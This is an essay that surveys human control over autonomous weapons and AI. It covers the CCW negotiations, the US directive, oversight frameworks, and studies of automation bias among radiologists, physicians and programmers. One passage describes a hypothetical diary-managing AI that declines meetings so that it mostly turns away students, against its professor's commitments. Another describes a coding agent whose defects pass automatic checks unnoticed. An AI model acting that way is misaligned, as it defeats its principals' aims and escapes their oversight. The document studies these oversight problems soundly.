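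A dispute about what happens after activation mattered more in practice than the order of the words. The Chair's draft allowed people to exercise control indirectly if they determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that it would comply with IHL. Ireland wanted to add that they must remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return.

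Norway replied that the Irish wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a new judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. This seems to answer Singapore's point, because a two-hour search leaves time for reassessment and a five-second interception does not.

In the debate, Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. An officer may study a valley carefully and decide in good faith that no civilians are there, only for refugees to arrive after she launches an autonomous weapon. She has met a standard of care, but that does not help the refugees if she cannot recall the weapon.

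The American delegation responded to this problem by proposing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". Much depends on when someone judges feasibility. If an army buys a weapon without a radio link, its own decision ensures that recall will never be feasible. The duty to choose means of attack that reduce civilian harm offers some protection, but only if commanders have a recallable weapon to choose.

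The Chair's summary of the final report describes control and human judgement as necessary to ensure compliance with international law. It does not specify how much ability to intervene an officer must keep once the weapon is in the air.

### The case for new rules

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting all others. In August 2026 it published a working paper on the contents of a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). Many states that want a treaty take a similar approach.

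The ban on unpredictable weapons follows closely from the existing rules, since an officer who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot weigh them. Critics can fairly ask what the ban would add. Austria argues that it would add legal clarity, because without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. Under a general rule, the army that wants a weapon decides whether it is predictable enough, but a treaty could specify what that army has to show.

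A ban on weapons that target people would go further than current law, which allows attacks on enemy fighters. Supporters can point out that a person's legal status depends on conduct and intention more than a tank's does. Sri Lanka listed recognising surrender among the tasks that need human reasoning. The moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill also applies here. But the ban would restrict defenders. An automatic gun covering a fenced border strip that civilians never enter might comply with all three IHL rules, yet the ban would still forbid it to fire at attacking soldiers.

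Treaty supporters also worry about responsibility. Panama told the experts that human control is needed partly to determine who is liable if an autonomous weapon commits a violation. But the reprimand after the F-18 shootdown showed that naming someone responsible is not enough.

### The case for relying on existing law

The United States argues that the law protects civilians by regulating the effects of attacks, and that the human involvement needed to control those effects varies. In the Lieber Institute article's example, a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. A single threshold would be too strict for the counter-drone system or too lax for the munition. The United States also argues that fixed standards would handicap its forces against opponents who ignore those standards.

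In some respects the American proposals were stricter than the Chair's draft. The draft required that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. The US delegation called this too weak because the rules on attacks require people to actually limit those effects where necessary. The delegation said three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

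The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets no minimum. The government that uses the weapon also decides what was appropriate, and outsiders have little to measure that decision against. In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are broadly sympathetic to the flexible standard, but they warn that it could become a formality in a long war without minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

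Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and a ban adopted too early would forgo that benefit. Russia accepts human control as an important means of complying with IHL but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. That flexibility suits armies with very different equipment, but it would also let a state count almost any arrangement as control, including the "warm body" at the console that Hawley described.

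Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law, and "must" applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. This position is legally sound, because a state that has not joined Additional Protocol I should not acquire the protocol's duties through an expert report. Türkiye also said that its consent did not mean it recognised the wording as settled customary law, which will make it harder for a court or another government to use the text against it.

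China's position shows how little a state's preferred terms reveal about the limits it would accept. China wanted human control at the core of the text, with judgement as a part of it, which aligned it with many treaty supporters. Yet it found limits on a weapon's scale of operation, duration and area too restrictive, and suggested keeping only the limit on types of targets. It argued that different battlefields call for different ways of satisfying the same legal principles. Under China's suggestion, an officer would have to specify armoured vehicles, but the text would not mention limits on duration or area, such as the two hours or the valley.

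Ukraine supported more detailed wording. It wanted to add humanity and military necessity to the listed principles and keep the explanation of what control involves. Its delegate said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should choose it aware that some actors could exploit the gap. Ukraine also defended the list of practical measures, which it considered well founded in IHL, with parallels dating back to the Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1907.

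### The American directive

The United States has a policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2023 version was still current according to the Lieber Institute's account of 4 May 2026, and Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, also cites it.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. The directive also requires realistic testing and a legal review.

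Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve some weapons before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve them again before forces receive them. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and keeps the weapon within its limits. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

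Several categories are exempt from the senior review. One is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, a boundary similar to the one in the CCW text. Another is weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. This exemption appears to cover Patriot in automatic mode, so the review would not apply to the arrangement behind the F-18 shootdown. The speed of a salvo is a reason for the exemption, but supervision depends on the operator understanding the system's settings, and that understanding was missing in the F-18 incident.

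The directive is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress or other states. A company that supplies AI to the military and relies on existing policy may therefore lose some of its protection when the policy changes. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon rejected additional contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons in its dispute with the AI company Anthropic and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

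### A mandate without a legal form

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the Review Conference of November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count includes states that were merely open to negotiating a binding instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains, so it is not quite comparable with the earlier figures.

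But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already covers the technology. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

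Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument instead of elements for one. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The outcome also missed the UN Secretary-General's target. According to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

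At the preparatory meeting in September, the United States said that the experts needed more time to work out how the IHL rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year and specialised subgroups. Austria had argued earlier in the meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Both could be right, because more time helps with technical questions but does not by itself persuade a government that rejects a treaty.

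If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, any of the CCW's 128 parties could still block it. Even if all the parties agree, the protocol will bind only the states that choose to join it.

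## The conditions that make oversight effective

Neither the AI Act nor the CCW experts' text explains how to tell whether an overseer can prevent harm. Some researchers have tried to answer this question by describing what the overseer needs, and others by describing how the machine must relate to the people responsible for it.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, each of which she needs to avert a danger reliably. The conditions are causal power (some available action would avert the danger), epistemic access (she knows about the danger and the action), self-control (she is able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (she wants to carry it out).

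A worker supervising a factory robot may know that its stop button is broken, watch attentively and want to protect her colleagues, but she lacks causal power because she cannot stop the robot. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option". An organisation can create one without any technical fault, for instance if an admissions committee never reads its reviewer's objections. An inspector can check for causal power by having the overseer intervene and seeing whether the outcome changes.

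Having no real choice also affects how people see their own part in an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had one.

The Patriot director in the F-18 shootdown had causal power and acceptable intentions but lacked epistemic access, and did not realise what the order to ready the launchers would do. An overseer needs to know the system's state, the risks, the possible interventions and their effects, but only well enough to do the job. An inspector can test this by asking the overseer, during operation, what the system is doing and what pressing each button would do.

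Self-control means being able to choose any available action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The supervisor may then lack self-control despite having working controls, good training and good intentions. Inattention soon reduces what the supervisor knows as well, so a clearer example of a failure of self-control alone is an operator who sees the danger, has a working button and freezes. Someone who hits the button by reflex does count as self-controlled. Because self-control depends on fatigue and boredom, a check early in a shift reveals little about the operator's self-control near the end.

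An overseer can meet the other conditions and still use her position to cause harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting duties can have a similar but milder effect. A recruiter may have to prevent unfair rejections and also invite only the strongest candidates, even though she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the Act deals with conduct rather than motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intent, but suggests that satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. An inspector can check what the organisation rewards and whose cases the overseer overturns.

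A measure that strengthens one condition can weaken another. For example, requiring overseers to justify every override may make them more attentive, but it may also deter them from acting on a suspected error they cannot yet explain.

The definition requires "sufficient" power and knowledge without saying how much. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because settings differ too much for a single threshold, and the AI Act's functional standard can be defended in much the same way. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A hospital or an army therefore has to write down what its own overseers must know before it can check whether they know it.

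On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. The Patriot director lacked the necessary knowledge, so they would not have been responsible for the launch. This seems too lenient when someone is to blame for their own ignorance, and it seems to overlook the people who designed the controls or the training when the fault is theirs.

### Tracking and tracing

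Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole chain of people and machines. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

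The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer wants a weapon to hold fire if children are near the target. The weapon tracks that reason only if both of these statements are true:

- If children were present, the weapon would detect them and hold fire.
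- If no children were present, the weapon would not report any.

Both must hold across a realistic range of circumstances, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking does not require perfection, and they accept that people may have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose.

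The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

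A weapon can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon searching an empty valley reliably recognises armoured vehicles and would break off if civilians arrived, as its commander wants. The programmers know that it fails in towns, but they consider its use the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but believes the weapon works anywhere. The weapon tracks her reasons in the valley, but nobody both understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its use. This may cause no harm until someone sends the weapon to a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this division between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap.

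Conversely, an officer may know that a weapon cannot recognise surrender, accept responsibility for using it, and launch it in the hope that nobody surrenders. The weapon's behaviour traces back to her, but it does not track her wish to spare soldiers who surrender.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack. Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro want a human decision close in time to every attack, while the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that proper targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be remote in time and space, but they doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding they need.

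They regard both conditions as met even when a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon still responds to her reasons, however bad. Meaningful human control then makes her culpable but does not make the attack acceptable.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should instead track the reasons that really count for or against an action, whatever motivates its user. On that reading, the unlawful attack would fail the tracking condition. But he acknowledges that if such reasons apply to everyone, tracking them cannot show who controls the system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons belong to a role. For example, a commander has a duty to spare civilians because she is in command. They accept that this reply works only where someone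 holds such a role.

### Whether anyone can measure these conditions

Critics often object that tracking and tracing are too abstract to apply. An engineer has to know whose reasons count, which of those reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than an actionable theory. Tracking is especially hard to verify because it concerns what a system would have done in situations that did not occur.

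One reply is to translate the conditions into properties that designers can work on. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four:

- The system has explicit boundaries that cover where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not what it ought to do.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the situation and of each other.
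- Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Designers can also divide the relevant reasons into levels. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes an approach that does this for partly automated cars. A driver has moral reasons, such as obeying traffic rules, strategic ones, such as getting home, tactical ones, such as overtaking, and operational ones, such as steering. An evaluator can compare the car's behaviour with the reasons at each level.

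Good behaviour at one level does not guarantee it at another. Baum and colleagues point out that a car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. They also imagine an AI assistant that manages a professor's diary. It has a good local reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students, despite the professor's commitment to supervising them. Someone who reviewed the refusals one by one might approve them all.

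Researchers can also stage situations that would otherwise remain hypothetical. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car. In every automated run, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision unless the driver intervened. In one mode the driver and the automation steered together, and in the other the automation yielded when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. After each run, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car. The less understood they felt, the more their steering tended to conflict with the automation's.

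The researchers call this preliminary evidence for their method, since the drivers were young and came from one university community. The ratings also measure how much control drivers felt they had, and a driver can feel in control even when the car is about to hit someone. Interviews have a similar limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study that applied tracking and tracing to 103 Tesla users, and notes that the method locates failures but doesn't produce a compliance score.

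The objection is therefore stronger against measuring meaningful human control with a single number than against using the conditions to look for particular faults, such as a commander who overestimates her weapon. An organisation can correct such faults without a score.

### Goals and layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by its result, the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". This definition complements the conditions an overseer must meet. A hospital may go a year without an accident because its overseers are good or because it was lucky, and where serious harm is rare, it would take a long time to find out which. Checking whether overseers meet the conditions gives earlier evidence of effectiveness, and tracking harm shows whether meeting them made any difference.

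Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, has three increasingly demanding goals. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means she recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy means she corrects errors and keeps good outputs, ideally so well that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

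Suppose software for reading head scans makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and a radiologist working alone makes 30. If she reads the blurred scans that the software cannot process, she achieves handover. If she corrects 12 of the software's 20 mistakes, she also achieves a good deal of error detection. But if she overturns 15 correct results as well, 23 mistakes remain, more than the software makes alone. She would have to overturn fewer than 12 correct results to achieve synergy. Because a missed haemorrhage is usually worse than a false alarm, however, 23 mistakes could still do less harm than 20. An organisation should therefore decide which goal it is pursuing, and which harms matter most, before it judges its overseers.

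Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people stop or correct individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system or reorganise the work. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts. A radiologist can correct the software's reading of one scan but may never notice that it misses more haemorrhages in one group of patients. A safety team can find this pattern in the records, but too late to help the patients already affected. The people in each layer need their own power and knowledge.

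Dividing oversight among several people creates a risk that each will rely on the others. Researchers who documented a hiring system found that responsibility could become diffuse between its two formally designated overseers.

### The template for a hospital and a weapon

Gaube and colleagues provide a template to help organisations plan oversight. It covers the task, the AI system, the people and their organisation, and, for each layer, a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans, but not for a weapon. The table below condenses their head CT case and applies the template to the weapon that searches a valley for two hours, assuming it has a camera and a radio link.

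| Template entry | Head CT software | Autonomous weapon over a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Task and main risk | Find haemorrhages and other urgent conditions; a missed one delays treatment | Destroy enemy armoured vehicles; the weapon may kill civilians or soldiers who have surrendered |
| AI system and weaknesses | Flags suspicious scans and moves them up the queue; less reliable after surgery, with patient movement or on unfamiliar scanners | Matches sensor data to a target description; may confuse farm machinery with armour and cannot recognise surrender |
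| Organisation | Radiology department with reporting targets and emergency procedures | Military unit with a chain of command and rules of engagement |
| Real-time overseer | Radiologist who writes the report | Officer who ordered the launch, helped by an operator |
| Monitor | Compare the flag with the images and the patient's history | Watch the valley, the weapon's position and the state of the link |
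| Assess risk | Judge whether following the software could harm this patient | Judge whether the assessment made before launch still holds |
| Decide | Use clinical judgement, with fixed rules for critical findings | Apply abort rules set before launch, such as "civilians in the area" |
| Intervene | Override the software, seek a second opinion or alert the stroke team | Redirect, recall or disable the weapon |
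| Systemic layer | Senior radiologists and safety staff review error patterns weekly or monthly; they can retrain, restrict or suspend the software | Weapons specialists compare recordings with the intended targets after each mission; they can change the target description or ground the weapon |
| Compliance layer | Compliance officers and regulators audit use; regulators can withdraw approval | Military lawyers and inspectors check use against the legal review; the command can withdraw authorisation |

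Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report. The general must compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, given any civilians nearby, and judge whether it can comply with international humanitarian law in that place. The mission may require closer supervision than usual, and staff must be able to deactivate the weapon immediately. The general must also consider how well trained the operators are and whether the enemy could tamper with the software or take control of the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that an official duty to assess all this does not mean commanders can do it in practice.

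The two overseers also have access to different information. The radiologist has the original images and can reach her own diagnosis without the software, while the officer sees only what the link transmits. If the enemy jams the link, she can no longer monitor or intervene, and the remaining layers can only prevent harm on later missions.

Someone still has to check whether the people named in a completed template can carry out the plan it describes. Gaube and colleagues used their four cases to show that the template is practical, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

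### When the overseers cannot meet a condition

Each of Sterz and colleagues' conditions is necessary, so if the overseers cannot meet one, the organisation should change the task, restrict the system or not deploy it. It cannot make up for a broken stop button with more training, or for a tired supervisor by adding a second tired one.

Gaube and colleagues leave open the general question of what should happen when meaningful oversight is unachievable, but a similar rule applies in their air traffic control case. If safety staff find that controllers cannot oversee a system adequately, they have operations restricted, ask the developers for a redesign, and inform regulators, who may change the certification requirements. Many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

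If the officer cannot count on the radio link to the weapon in the valley, she could limit its task to attacking a particular tank that she has identified herself. She could restrict the weapon to a small area for a few minutes, so that her assessment has little time to become outdated. If civilians could still enter unseen, she should not launch it. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night could let the software reorder the queue but not issue reports, or use the software only for patients whose results a doctor is available to check.

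Refusing to deploy a system can also lead to deaths, as it would if an army switched off its automatic defence against missile salvos. The rule applies where an organisation relies on oversight to make a system acceptable. If the organisation believes the system is safe enough without an overseer, it should present evidence for that and not count a person who cannot intervene as a safeguard.

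## How well people catch machine errors

An overseer can miss a machine's error even with a working stop button, good information and the right intentions. Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, in aviation, and many recent experiments on it come from medicine. People also reject correct advice, so making overseers more sceptical can cause as many mistakes as it prevents.

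### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured errors of commission in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

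| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right ones also help people. Comparing people's accuracy with their unaided work measures the harm more directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

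Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham studied errors of omission in a pilot experiment published in July 2026 and covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the 60 cases analyzed, 14 were cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when readers used the tool, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That difference is small compared with the drop in detection, so reduced looking probably explains only part of the drop.

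The same readers handled false alarms much better. They correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, up from 21% when they worked alone. Readers can inspect a false flag and dismiss it, but the tool gives them nothing to check when it misses a cancer. Chen's team therefore suggested that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers without adding many more flags, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more flags and 25 seconds on cases with none.

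Some people are misled by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group had only three readers, so the study is too small to show how much experience protects people, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were still clearly susceptible to AI errors.

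Language models add a further difficulty because their mistakes come in fluent, well-argued prose. From June to August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Those scores cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

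### Losing attention when failures are rare

People become more likely to miss a signal as it becomes rarer and as their watch goes on, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Someone who oversees a reliable system faces both problems. If software makes one serious mistake in 1,000 scans, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day will encounter one about once a month, without knowing which day to expect it.

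Improving the machine can make the overseer worse at catching the errors that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Total errors may still fall, since a better machine makes fewer. But an organisation cannot assume that an overseer who caught 80% of the old system's errors will catch 80% of the new one's.

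In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed this loss of scrutiny in people working with an AI coding agent. One of the 12 regular generative AI users they interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes introduced one that made the checks fail. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed those that passed while remaining highly confident.

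A visible failure can also make people more careful. One interviewee said that seeing an AI cite a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews don't show whether this care lasts, so organisations should not rely on past failures to keep overseers alert.

### Losing track and losing skill

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge warned that people lack this grasp when they have to take over from a machine.

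The programmers in Dissanayake's study had to judge code they had not written. Many of those who missed a silent defect had reviewed the code, but they had run generic checks that could not reveal the defect, or had seen evidence of it and misread it. Activity logs would still have shown them busy reviewing. One person interviewed earlier described giving an agent a task, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result, which leaves no chance to notice a mistake while the agent is working.

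An overseer with poor situational awareness does not know enough to find the machine's mistake, and needs better information or an earlier role in the work. This problem differs from automation bias, because someone can distrust the machine and still lack that knowledge. It also differs from a lapse of attention, because looking harder at unfamiliar code does not reveal what the code was supposed to do.

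Skill decay, which Bainbridge also predicted, is slower. One of Dissanayake's interviewees, a programmer, said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Such reports are weak evidence of how much skill people lose, and most experiments on overseers are too short to measure a change that takes months. They also test people who learned the job without AI, so the results may overstate how well a future radiologist who has rarely read a scan without it would catch its errors.

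### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken identification.

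*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both errors in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

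People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI in novices, excessive trust in people who know a little, and better judgement in people who know a lot. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The switching rate counts changes to both right and wrong answers, so it is a better measure of how much people relied on the AI than of whether they were right to.

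In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

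In the same study, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they considered only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their analysis includes 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with a different one.

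### Whether people and AI do better together

An overseer who sometimes follows bad advice and sometimes rejects good advice may still improve on the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

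In the experiments, people with AI did considerably better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination therefore did not, on average, achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same research team show this pattern. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, while people reached 81% and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good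 at judging when to trust the machine.

This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff. The review also predates the current language models, so a finding from 2022 that people beat the AI at some task may no longer hold. As models improve, they outperform people at more tasks, and having a person make the final decision on those tasks tends to lower accuracy.

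Later medical trials largely fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Physicians who could use a language model scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The difference was not significant, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

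A 2026 trial got better results by changing how physicians and the model worked together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested 70 clinicians on the same kind of cases. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case independently, then compared its diagnoses with the clinician's, pointed out disagreements and critiqued both. Clinicians with this system scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored about 90%, but the difference between it and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. The assisted clinicians therefore gained most of the benefit that Goh's physicians had missed, but the trial did not show that they added anything to the AI's accuracy.

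### Which remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy but one of the least reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how explanations can appear to help without making people better at finding errors. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that analysed photographs and technical specifications. Participants who saw explanations made more accurate decisions, but they also followed the AI's advice more often whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, following it more often improved their accuracy.

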